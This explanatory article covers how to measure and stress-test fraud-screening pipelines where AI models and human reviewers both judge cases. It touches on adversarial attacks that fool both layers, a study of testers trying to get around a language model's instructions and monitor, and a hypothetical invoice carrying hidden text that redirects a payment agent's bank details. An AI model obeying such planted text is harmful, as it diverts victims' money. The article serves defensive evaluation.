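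Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, tested another AI system in the same programme and noted that nobody examined the women whom only the AI flagged. The count also leaves out cancers that both layers missed and that stayed hidden for two years, so the 69% is too low. But some interval cancers probably weren't visible at screening, which makes the 69% too high as a measure of avoidable misses.

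### Why random audits find too few misses

The operator in the running example has 25 misses a day among 98,000 auto-cleared cases, so finding 100 misses would take about 390,000 uniform random audits. At 490 audits a day, that would take about 800 days, and the operator would probably have replaced the model by then.

That count also assumes the auditors recognise every bad case. People in the running example miss 55% of what the model misses, so ordinary reviewers would recognise only 45 of the 100 and miss the 55 joint failures the audit was supposed to count.

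Three practical ways to improve the estimate of joint failure are to audit the riskier cases more heavily, wait for outcomes from outside the pipeline, and have someone else review the same cases.

**Stratified sampling** means dividing the auto-cleared cases into groups, usually by score, and auditing each group at its own known rate. Suppose the 8,000 highest-scoring auto-cleared cases contain 20 of the 25 misses and the other 90,000 contain five. The team could spend 400 of its 490 daily audits on the first group and 90 on the second. Thorough auditors would then find about one miss a day instead of one every eight days, so finding 100 would take about 100 days.

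To undo the uneven sampling, each case counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A miss from the first group counts as 20 and a miss from the second as 1,000. The conditional failure rate is then

(total weight of misses that people also missed) / (total weight of all model misses)

Pinterest has run a system of this kind daily for over a year, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). The system picks posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. Samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. A language model labels the posts, which cuts the cost by about 95%. Labelling by a model is reasonable for measuring how common violations are, but it is a poor way to find joint failures because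 the labelling model may fail on the same cases as the model under audit.

Uneven weights have a price. Suppose the example team finds 100 misses in the high-scoring group and one in the other. That one case carries a third of the total weight, and by a standard formula for effective sample size,

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

the 101 cases are worth about nine equally weighted ones. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, weighting by the risk score made the interval 46% narrower. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made it 2.9 times as wide as that. The example team should audit more of the low-scoring group, where a successful attack on the model would also put its payments.

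Stratification doesn't require a good classifier. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, explain that a poor one makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it. They simulated audits of a keyword filter that was right on nearly 95% of comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones. The best stratified designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They recommend using groups of equal size and labeling a small pilot sample in each to decide how to allocate the remaining labels, though too many groups waste labels on pilots. Toxic comments made up 4.1% of the comments their filter let through, so an operator looking for much rarer cases will need larger pilots.

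**Late outcomes** cost almost nothing to collect, but they take time. The payment company Stripe waited about 60 days for disputes to arrive before using payments as training data (Manapat, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*). In the running example, the model misses three stolen-card payments and three hijacked-account payments a day. If customers dispute 80% of them, 100 known misses accumulate in about 21 days, plus the wait for disputes to arrive.

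**A second independent review** can reveal bad cases that the first reviewer passed. It also allows an estimate of how many both passed. If reviewers A and B find N_A and N_B bad cases, with N_AB in common, the simplest estimate of the number that neither found is

(N_A − N_AB) · (N_B − N_AB) / N_AB

We can estimate how many cases reviewers A and B both missed by multiplying the number only A found by the number only B found, then dividing by the number both found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) shows that this estimate can be badly off in small samples and derives a better one, which adds 1 to each of the two multiplied numbers and subtracts 2 from the denominator. If A finds 40 cases, B finds 35 and they share 20, the simple formula gives 15 missed cases. The better one gives about 19, with a standard deviation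 of 9.

The formulas assume that every bad case is equally easy to find, but a joint-failure audit can't assume this. If the model and the people in the running example both reviewed all 100,000 cases, the simple formula would estimate that they jointly missed 2.5 bad cases a day, when the true figure is about 14. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same undercount in disease surveillance and recommends at least three sources, because dependence between two sources can't be detected from those two alone. The formula's answer is therefore best read as a minimum, and a second review is most useful when it adds evidence, such as a call to the shop.

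| Method | Effort to find 100 model misses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random audit | 390,000 audits, or 800 days | Too slow to be useful alone |
| Stratified audit | 49,000 audits, or 100 days | Few cases from the lowest scores |
| Chargebacks | 21 days of payments and a 60-day wait | Frauds that no customer disputes |
| Second review | Twice the reviews of the audit it checks | Cases that both reviewers find hard |

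Most operators will need chargebacks for volume and a stratified audit for what chargebacks leave out.

### Selective labels

Relying on chargebacks can greatly understate joint failure. In the earlier comparison of two human teams, 19 of the model's 25 daily misses were fake refund photos, which nobody disputes because the customer is the fraudster. Team A would miss 65% of those photos, but only 15% of the stolen-card and hijacked-account payments that the model missed. An auditor who relied on chargebacks would therefore report a conditional failure rate of 15% for Team A, when the true rate is 53%.

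This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are visible for only some cases. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test to only some patients, so an earlier test looks more or less accurate than it is.

Blocking causes the same problem, since a blocked payment never produces a dispute. People in the running example block about 395 payments a day. If a new model would have approved 100 of them, the bank can't tell from its records how many frauds that would have let through. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of loans, where the records show whether approved borrowers repaid but not whether rejected applicants would have.

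Some comparisons are still possible when many outcomes are hidden. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly assign cases to people with or without AI help. Both groups then contain about the same share of bad cases, so a group that lets fewer bad cases through must have stopped more of them. The trial can therefore measure the difference in the groups' errors exactly. For a model that has only run on past data, the trial can give only a range.

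Statistical adjustment doesn't always eliminate that range. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), this is harder when the decision-maker saw something that the records lack. For example, a fraud analyst may have heard a nervous voice on the phone.

The direct remedy is to decide some cases at random. Manapat suggests approving a random 5% of the payments that the model would block and counting each as 20. In an invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold. The company lets 5,000 of them through and 4,000 turn out to be fraud, which implies 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. If each of the 5,000 counted only once, the model would seem to catch 4,000 of 14,000, or 29%.

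Releasing blocked payments costs money, so Manapat would approve more payments near the threshold and very few with the highest scores. If the example bank released 5% of the payments its reviewers block, it would let through about 19 frauds a day, or $9,500, and calling those customers instead would cost less.

Insurers have the same problem when they choose which claims to investigate. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted risk and retrains its model on the results. The model could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud no matter how many claims the insurer investigated. Choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to their predicted risk, appeared to fix this.

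### When the human verdict serves as the truth

Many operators grade the model against their reviewers' verdicts because those are the labels they have. But when the model and the reviewer both pass a bad case, the operator records it as good, so the measured number of joint failures is zero, whatever the real number.

The model also looks better than it is. In the running example, people would catch 400 of the 500 bad cases if they reviewed everything. The model misses about 11 of those 400, so its miss rate appears to be 2.8% instead of 5%.

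*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a test that detects 80% of infections is evaluated against another that detects only half. If the two tests' errors are independent, the first test still appears to detect 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, it appears to detect 96%. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that independent errors in the reference often make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better.

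An experiment on knee X-rays suggests that the choice of reference can also change how much AI help appears to improve accuracy. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students judge 50 images with and without an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who couldn't see the labels, called 23 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

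The panel isn't a perfect reference either. Its members often disagreed before they conferred, and 27 images give less statistical power than 50. Still, an operator can adopt the "unclear" verdict and report the conditional failure rate twice, once counting unclear cases as bad and once without them.

False alarms distort audits even more when bad cases are rare. If r is the share of bad cases that reviewers catch and f the share of good cases they wrongly block, then

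measured share of bad cases = r · true share + f · (1 − true share)

People in the running example catch 45% of the model's misses and wrongly block 1% of good cases. An audit of auto-cleared cases would therefore put the share of bad ones at about 1%, some 40 times the true 0.026%. Dobi and colleagues give a correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the same formula for human checks of AI answers. The formula works when f is small compared with the true share, but here it would be nearly useless. If f were 1% but the operator believed it was 0.95%, the corrected estimate would be more than five times too high. It is safer to investigate every case that auditors want to block before counting it as a miss by the model.

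### Automating only where recent audits support it

By the time an operator has enough outcomes, they describe the past. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a way to take the age of the evidence into account, called freshness-constrained audit capacity. It treats automation as something that the operator has to justify again in each period:

1. Fix the scoring model and list candidate score bands, such as "approve everything below 0.04". Set a limit on the share of fraud among approved cases and a separate limit on good cases among blocked ones.
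2. Audit cases at random with the same known probability, including those the model would decide alone.
3. Use only the audits whose outcomes have arrived. With a three-day delay, Monday's audits first count on Thursday.
4. For each band, take a window of past audits chosen before anyone sees the errors. Count the audits and errors and work out the average age of the evidence.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate and add an allowance for change since the audits.
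6. Automate the widest band that passes. If approval and blocking bands overlap, keep the approvals and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send everything else to people, and count audits of automated cases as part of their workload.

The test in steps 5 and 6 is

upper bound + L · average age of the evidence ≤ limit

where L is the fastest rise in the error rate that the operator is prepared to assume, per day or other period. It has to choose L before seeing the audit errors.

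In one of Deng's examples, the operator had 6,643 audits, of which 85 (1.28%) found fraud. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, under the 2% limit, so with L set to zero the model could approve cases scoring up to 0.0373. It approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. People decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. The evidence was 15 days old on average, so an L above about 0.006 percentage points a day would have ruled out this score band.

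Deng tested the method on three sets of real transactions, with simulated audits and a delay of three periods.

| | IEEE-CIS online payments | ULB-Worldline card payments | Elliptic++ bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a period | Day | Hour | Dataset time step |
| Limit on fraud among approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share of cases audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Automated, assuming no drift | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
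| Reviewed by people, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Automated if L is 1% of the limit | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| Automated if L is 2.5% of the limit | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| Automated if L is 10% of the limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The headline figures in the fourth row therefore depend heavily on the assumption that nothing changes. They also depend on the scoring model, and with a simpler one the three shares fell to 35.6%, 52.7% and 36.4%.

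Auditing more cases can reduce the total number that people have to review. For the online payments, people had to review 27.0% of all cases when 5% were audited, but only 23.2% when 10% were audited, because the larger audit provided enough evidence to automate more. Auditing 30% raised the share to 37.6%.

A 2% limit can also sound stricter than it is, because it only limits fraud as a share of approved payments. On the online payments, the average results imply that the model approved nearly a third of all the fraud while staying within the limit. A bank should also set a limit on missed fraud and check it by value, because on the card payments, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

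### What past audits cannot certify

Deng also proves that no rule can guarantee the current error rate from past audits and current scores alone. When a rule automates cases whose outcomes nobody knows yet, the records up to that moment are consistent with all of those cases being good and with all of them being bad. The rule makes the same decision either way, so in one of the two scenarios it is wrong on every case. Only an assumption about how fast things can change rules out the scenario in which all the cases are bad.

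Deng's method performs poorly when that assumption is wrong. In a stress test where the true error rate was 5% above the limit, the method wrongly allowed automation in at most about 4% of runs when the allowance was right. With half the necessary allowance, the highest rate was 61%, and with none it was almost 100%. Too large an allowance was safe but led the method to reject automation in nearly every case. Past data were little help in choosing L, because the simulated audits were too sparse to give a useful upper bound on earlier changes.

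An operator can make a sensible guess about the size of ordinary drift, such as a change in shopping habits. An attacker, however, chooses when the change happens and can make it as large as the trick allows. In the earlier gift-card example, the model normally approves two frauds among about 950 good orders, or 0.2%. On the first day of the attack, it approves 45, or about 4.5%. An allowance large enough to cover that jump would exceed a 2% limit by itself, so the method would never automate these orders. With a smaller allowance, it would keep automating them until there was enough evidence of the increase.

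Fast audits shorten this gap but never eliminate it. An operator that expects attacks has to limit what it can lose during the gap, because a certificate based on last month's payments doesn't cover that period.

### An acceptance rule

The limit on losses gives the operator a way to decide which conditional failure rate is acceptable. For auto-cleared cases, let V be the value of one fraudulent payment, a the audit rate and U the upper end of the 95% interval for the conditional failure rate. If one catch ends an attack, the average loss before discovery is at most V / [a · (1 − U)]. To keep it below a budget B, the operator should require

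U ≤ 1 − V / (a · B)

With $500 payments, a 2% audit rate and a budget of $50,000 per attack, U, the upper bound on the team's miss rate, must be 50% or less. The team that missed 30 of 100 cases meets this limit because its upper bound is 40%. A team that missed 3 of 10 has the same miss rate but an upper bound of 60%, so it would need more evidence to meet the limit. For $2,000 payments, a 2% audit rate would be too low even if the reviewers missed nothing. With an upper bound of 40%, the operator would have to audit at least 6.7% of these payments.

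Where both layers review every case and either can block it, the operator should limit the ordinary daily loss instead:

upper bound on the model's miss rate · U · bad cases per day · V ≤ daily budget

If the model misses at most 6% of the 500 bad cases each day, and human reviewers miss at most 40% of those (U), the pipeline misses at most 12 bad cases a day. At $500 each, they cost at most $6,000 a day.

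The rule should apply separately to each attack type, each value range, and the lowest-scoring auto-cleared cases. An average over all types would hide the fake refund photos. A type doesn't pass just because it has no known misses, since it's possible that nobody has looked for any. Until a type passes, the operator can send its cases to human reviewers, lower the maximum payment the model may approve, or audit more of its cases.

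Testing more types makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If ten types are all exactly at their limits, the chance is about 22%. Using 99.5% intervals lowers it to about 2.5% and raises the upper bound for 30 misses in 100 from 40% to 44%.

How often to measure again depends on how quickly new misses accumulate. The example bank gets 2.4 disputed stolen-card payments a day, so it could remeasure that type about every six weeks, with a new sample of 100 each time. Comparing one sample with the next would reliably reveal only a large change, such as a rise from 30% to 49%. Pinterest, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the prevalence of violations. When its figures jump, staff first relabel the same posts and have experts check the most influential ones, in case the labeling changed rather than the content.

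A retrained model, a new vendor, different instructions or a new reviewer screen calls for a new measurement at once. The old interval describes the pipeline before the change, so the affected case types should go back to "not passed" until new reviews of known misses are in. A case type should also go back to "not passed" after a confirmed new attack that exploits it, even if every earlier measurement was good.

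## Testing whether an attack on one layer also defeats the other

A conditional failure rate measured on past misses covers only the attacks people have already tried. The rate may be low because the two layers have different weaknesses, or because nobody has looked for an attack that defeats both.

In the running example, one bad case in 100 gets past both layers if their errors are independent. An attacker who prepares 300 different cases therefore has a 95% chance of getting at least one past both. If he can also tell which cases the model will approve, he can submit only those, and one in five will get past the human reviewers (or more than half, if φ is 0.2). Low correlation lengthens the attacker's search but doesn't prevent it, so the operator needs to know how much work it adds.

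### A test with four arms

The operator takes bad cases of one type, such as fake refund claims, and divides them at random into four groups, or arms:

1. No attack. The cases stay as they are.
2. Attacks on the model. Testers revise each case to get the model's approval, and learn nothing about how people respond.
3. Attacks on people. Testers practise on human reviewers and never see the model's output.
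4. Attacks on both. Testers see how both layers respond.

Both layers then judge every finished case, regardless of where the router would have sent it. The final reviewers shouldn't be the ones the testers practised on, because the testers may have learned those reviewers' particular habits. Reviewers work at their normal pace, without seeing the model's verdict or knowing which cases belong to the test. If they normally see the verdict, a second group should judge the same cases with it on screen, to account for automation bias. Testers get equal time in each attacking arm, and the test runs on a copy of the pipeline so that no money moves.

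The transfer rate from the model to people comes from the second arm:

(attacks that defeat both layers) / (attacks that defeat the model)

The third arm gives the rate in the other direction. The extra cost of defeating both layers is the lowest cost per joint defeat in any arm minus the lowest cost of defeating one layer.

Here are invented counts for a pipeline in which both layers review every refund claim and either can block it.

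| | No attack | Attacks on the model | Attacks on people | Attacks on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Model misses | 10 | 120 | 16 | 90 |
| People miss | 40 | 46 | 80 | 84 |
| Both miss | 2 | 30 | 8 | 60 |
| Testers' hours | none | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Hours per joint defeat | none | 13.3 | 50 | 6.7 |

Without an attack, φ is exactly zero. Attacks on the model also beat people in 30 of 120 cases (25%), and attacks on people also beat the model in 8 of 80 (10%). However, testers who aimed at both layers beat both in 60 of 200 cases, at 6.7 hours each. Beating the model alone took 3.3 hours, so adding the second layer only about doubles the time an attacker needs.

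The operator should set the pass mark before the test. If a fake claim pays $500 and a forger's time is worth $50 an hour, the design fails if defeating both layers takes less than ten hours. This design fails even allowing for sampling error, because the 95% interval for the fourth arm runs from about 5.5 to 8.3 hours. An operator that skipped the fourth arm would have measured 13.3 hours and passed the design. The mark should be higher if attacks are reusable, rising to 100 hours if one method works for ten claims before investigators stop it.

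In a pipeline where only one layer decides each case, a low transfer rate protects the operator only through audits. The share of audited attacks that people catch is 1 minus the transfer rate, and this figure can replace the 60% assumed earlier. With a 2% audit rate and the 25% transfer rate above, people would first catch an attack on the model after an average of 67 uses. But people caught only a third of the fourth-arm attacks that beat the model, so an attacker who also prepares for auditors would get about 150 uses.

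Testing an attack on people is the expensive part, but *SCOOTER* (2025) concluded that fooling more models can't replace human judgement. It compared how hard it was for people to notice changes to images with how many of four other models the same images fooled. Collecting new human ratings cost $293 per attack method, which is little compared with the losses a bank would run the test to prevent.

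### Whether attacks on models also fool people

Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a model mislabel it while a person still sees the same object. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes affect people at all. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Some pictures were unaltered, and others had changes designed to make models give the wrong answer. As a control, the researchers flipped the same changes upside down before adding them, which added about as much noise but hardly ever fooled a model.

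In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on controls (95% confidence interval for the increase, 4 to 9 percentage points). In another condition, where neither answer was correct, people chose the one the attack favoured more often than chance would predict, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see. The changes had a much larger effect on models, with success rates of 57% to 89% against two that the researchers had not used to design them. People with no time limit generally weren't fooled.

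Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given object, such as a cat. With the smallest changes, people chose the version altered to resemble that object 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that was not used to design the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, which is closer to a reviewer's job, they made few errors.

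Attacks on a model can transfer to people much more strongly when the model more closely resembles human vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared attacks on ordinary image models with attacks on models trained to resist small changes. Attacks on ordinary models barely altered people's answers, but attacks of the same size on one of the resistant models made people abandon the original category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave that answer about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, but varying this between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

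When an operator trains its model to resist attacks, fewer attacks may succeed, but those that do may be more likely to fool people too. The changes in this experiment were about ten times as large as those the model had trained on, so a bank can't assume it will see the same effect. It can check by running the second arm before and after the training.

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, offer a possible explanation for why attacks transfer. An attack on a single model usually looks like noise, but averaging attacks on many models revealed recognisable shapes. People shown only these averages picked the original object from 20 options about 81% of the time. Some of what misleads models may therefore be information that people also use.

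Researchers disagree about how similarly people and models interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the wrong label a machine will give. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement was weak and fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Even if the first result holds, people who can predict a machine's mistake wouldn't necessarily make it themselves. All of these experiments used pictures of animals and other familiar things, so we can't use them to estimate how often a forged receipt or hateful post that fools one reviewer would also fool the other.

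### People and detectors on AI-made media

AI-made forgeries are closer to what reviewers face, but Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Is this real?* that researchers have mostly tested people and machines separately. Separate tests can't show whether both miss the same items.

On the photographs of damaged goods in Tan and colleagues' study, the majority of people and the majority of models were both wrong for 15.2% of the images. For another 18.8%, people were right and the models were wrong. The models never mistook a real photo for a fake, so all their errors were missed fakes. People therefore missed roughly 45% of the fakes that the models missed, compared with about 35% of all fakes. Tan and colleagues call the errors "largely uncorrelated", which is fair compared with the strong correlations between models, but a designer should still expect people to do worse than usual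 on fakes that the models miss.

People's suspicion also depended on the type of evidence. They wrongly rejected 51% of real receipts, often because they took creases and warped paper for signs of forgery, and missed 29% of fake ones. For photos of damaged electronics, they rejected 31% of real ones and missed 43% of fakes. A bank that measured only how many fake receipts its reviewers caught might mistake a general suspicion of receipts for skill at spotting forgeries, so the no-attack arm should include good cases too.

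Adding different kinds of detection software doesn't eliminate shared misses. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested 24 detector configurations from three families on 600 AI images. At least three-quarters of the detectors in every family labeled the same 96 images (16%) "real". If the families' failures were independent, there would be about 42 such images. The benchmark didn't test people, so those 96 images would be a good place to start looking for failures that people and AI share.

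In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game in which they heard real recordings and fakes from 138 speech systems. People caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% in a 2021 study, but recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. The researchers' own detector was right 94.5% of the time.

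People and the detector had some different weak spots. People did worst on fakes from commercial services, catching 61.3%, while the detector stayed above 90% on those. But fakes from systems built like language models were hard for both, with people catching 65.9% and the detector 83.7%. The older study, *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), also found that people and machines struggled with similar types of fake. These results are for groups of systems, so they don't show whether people and detectors failed on the same clips. The 2026 dataset records both verdicts for every clip, so other researchers could check. The detector might also do worse on a new speech system than its average suggests, since detectors often do badly on unfamiliar ones.

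There is less evidence on documents. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave three experienced loan reviewers packages of forged bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms, without telling them the files had been altered. The reviewers identified real evidence of the forgery in only 14 of 132 judgements (10.6%). All 14 relied on mismatched account or taxpayer numbers, and none of the visual clues they mentioned came from an actual edit. They found nine of the 23 mismatches within a single file, but only five of the 78 that required comparing files.

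This study can't be used to estimate a joint failure rate because it had three reviewers, no genuine files and no detector for comparison. The researchers also work with a company that sells fraud detection. The study does suggest leaving comparisons of numbers across files to software, which can do them more reliably than a hurried person. In three of the 15 files that reviewers called suspicious, they had raised concerns about features already present in the genuine originals. When scoring the four-arm test, an operator should ask reviewers for their reasons and count these lucky hits separately, since reviewers may not get lucky on the next forgery.

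The evidence on deception in text is mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that people's and models' errors differed most when they had to detect deception. But Shi and colleagues' raters caught none of the deceptive trading reports that Sonnet missed, so people may still miss a model's important errors even when the two tend to make different ones.

### Planted cases and airport screening

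People may behave differently in a four-arm test than in ordinary work, so the operator can plant cases in ordinary work to check them there. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the best-known example, which is used at airports. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to report a threat and then gets feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

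Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of inserted threats, but this hit rate probably overstates how many real threats they would catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images. After adjustment for the extra missed images in the sample, 34% looked unrealistic. Some showed a gun passing through a shoe, for instance, and others a weapon where no attacker would leave it. If screeners had found every unrealistic threat, their hit rate on the realistic ones would have been only about 82%.

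The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on inserted threats also do better on a separate certification test. It is less clear how the practice changes their work. It gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and in the experiments described earlier, planted targets helped people find more of the real ones. But screeners may also learn to look for signs of insertion instead of weapons.

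A fraud team can keep measuring the transfer rate by taking attacks from the second arm that beat the model and planting them among the audited cases. The share that people miss estimates the transfer rate under normal working conditions. Someone outside the review team should keep the list of planted cases and make sure that no planted claim pays out or affects a real customer's account.

### Why a passed test can mislead

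Reviewers may recognise the tests. At the airport, 65% of the threats inserted among loose items in a tray looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of those inserted into bags. Putting more of the threats in bags would make the tests more convincing, but Riz à Porta and colleagues would keep some in trays so that screeners continue to check trays. A fraud team has the same problem if its planted claims all come from new accounts or lack the untidy history of real claims. It can ask a few reviewers who won't take part in the test to guess which claims are planted, then replace the claims they identify too easily.

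Reviewers may also remember old tests. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people judged deepfake videos, learned the answers and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one set of videos and from 59.5% to 68.2% on another. The researchers caution that the gains may not extend to new videos. A team that reuses planted cases could therefore see its scores rise without getting better at catching new forgeries. Each reviewer should see a planted case only once, and the team should retire cases that colleagues have discussed.

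Finally, the testers may be less capable than real attackers. Suppose they need 12 hours to defeat both layers, so the design passes the ten-hour mark. A fraud ring that works twice as fast would need only six. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one, and a design that only just passes needs more work.

Testers' results are more informative when the testers are paid well and have time to adapt. *IH-Challenge* (2026) recruited 127 people to find ways around a language model's instructions and let them refine their attacks. Each combination of system and task carried a bounty for successful attacks, usually $510. One version added a separate monitor that checked the model's output. The researchers counted attempts as well as successes, and found that testers made more attempts against the better-protected versions but succeeded less often. An operator should also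 record attempts, because a low success rate means little if the testers gave up early. It can also recruit investigators who know from recent fraud cases what real attackers do.

### When to repeat the test

The operator should repeat this test after any change that requires remeasuring the conditional failure rate, such as a retrained model or a new reviewer screen. The operator can start by rerunning its stored attacks, which takes little work. If they still beat both layers with little effort, the design fails and testing can stop. If the new model stops them, testers still have to develop new attacks, because the stored ones exploited the old model's weaknesses.

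A new kind of forgery is as good a reason to rerun the test as a change inside the pipeline. In Tan and colleagues' study, changing only the image generator made both people and models miss most of the fakes. When a much better generator comes out, an operator that accepts photos as evidence should make a small batch of fakes with it that week and have both layers judge them. If both layers miss many of the fakes, the operator should require other evidence for claims that rely on photos until it has run the full test.

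## Working through the design for payment fraud

Payment fraud comes in two kinds that need different checks. In unauthorised fraud, a criminal makes the payment, for example with stolen card details or after taking over someone's account. In authorised fraud, the account holder makes the payment because a scammer has deceived them.

UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counted 248,070 authorised scams in 2025 in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). They made up only 6% of all payment frauds but 45% of the £1.28 billion lost. The average scam cost about £2,300, compared with about £184 for the average unauthorised fraud. In the first half of 2026, losses from scams rose 22% to £316 million while unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

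A bank that counts only how many frauds it stops could therefore overlook nearly half the money. The running example has the same gap, since its 500 daily bad cases are stolen cards, hijacked accounts and fake refund photos, with no scams.

### Evidence the fraudster can't supply

For a hijacked account, the best extra evidence is often a call to the owner. The bank should use a number it has held for a long time, because the thief may have changed the one on the account last week. The value of the call depends on how much more often honest customers confirm a payment than defrauded ones do:

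odds of fraud after a "yes" = odds before · P(customer says yes | fraud) / P(customer says yes | honest)

Suppose a payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, 98% of customers confirm payments they made, and 5% of customers whose accounts were hijacked mistakenly confirm the thief's payment. A "yes" then lowers the chance of fraud from 10% to about 0.6%.

In an authorised scam, the customer is making the payment, and the scammer may have told them what to say if the bank calls. If 98% of victims also say yes, the chance of fraud is still 10% after the call. The bank has paid for a call that added no information, and a reviewer who treats the answer as independent confirmation will release the money.

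Warnings have a similar weakness. UK Finance notes that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay despite them, and that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual. The bank usually still bears the cost even if it has recorded the customer's "yes". The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that UK payment firms rejected only 3% of scam claims in the year to March 2026 on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care.

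Talking to customers can still work when staff know something the scammer hasn't prepared the customer for. A UK scheme that trains branch staff to spot victims and call the police prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025. In one case, two customers had paid a roofing firm £16,000 for guttering and came back to pay another £15,000. Staff called the police, who arrested two roofers waiting outside in a van.

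For most scams, the bank should look at the account receiving the money. Its age, its recent payments and reports about it from other banks are harder for a scammer to manipulate than the customer's answers. Mobile networks can also supply banks with live warning signals.

A correct one-time passcode is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone other than the customer may have obtained it. According to UK Finance, criminals persuade customers to read out their passcodes, then use them to add the customers' cards to digital wallets.

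Payments by AI agents add another case in which the customer's answer doesn't help. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from a London think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices. A fraudster hides text in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details. If the bank asks, the owner will truthfully say that the agent had permission to pay. The useful check is to compare the bank details with those the supplier has used before.

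Refund claims need different evidence too. Fake photos account for 19 of the model's 25 daily misses, so the operator should ask the shop whether the goods came back instead of treating the customer's photo as proof. This could remove many of those misses, but the budget below does not include that reduction.

### Identity checks and AI-made documents

A new applicant often supplies both the identity document and the selfie that should match it. If the applicant can fake both, they control all the evidence, however many people and models review it.

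Criminals already try this. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe deepfakes at account opening and "selfie injections", in which a fraudster feeds a prepared image into the check instead of using the camera. They give no success rate, and both sell defences. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* over 220,000 cases filed with the UK's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, driven by account takeover and identity fraud. That total doesn't show how many involved AI. RUSI cites a 370% rise in UK fraud reports that name AI as an enabler, though victims may also have become better at recognising AI.

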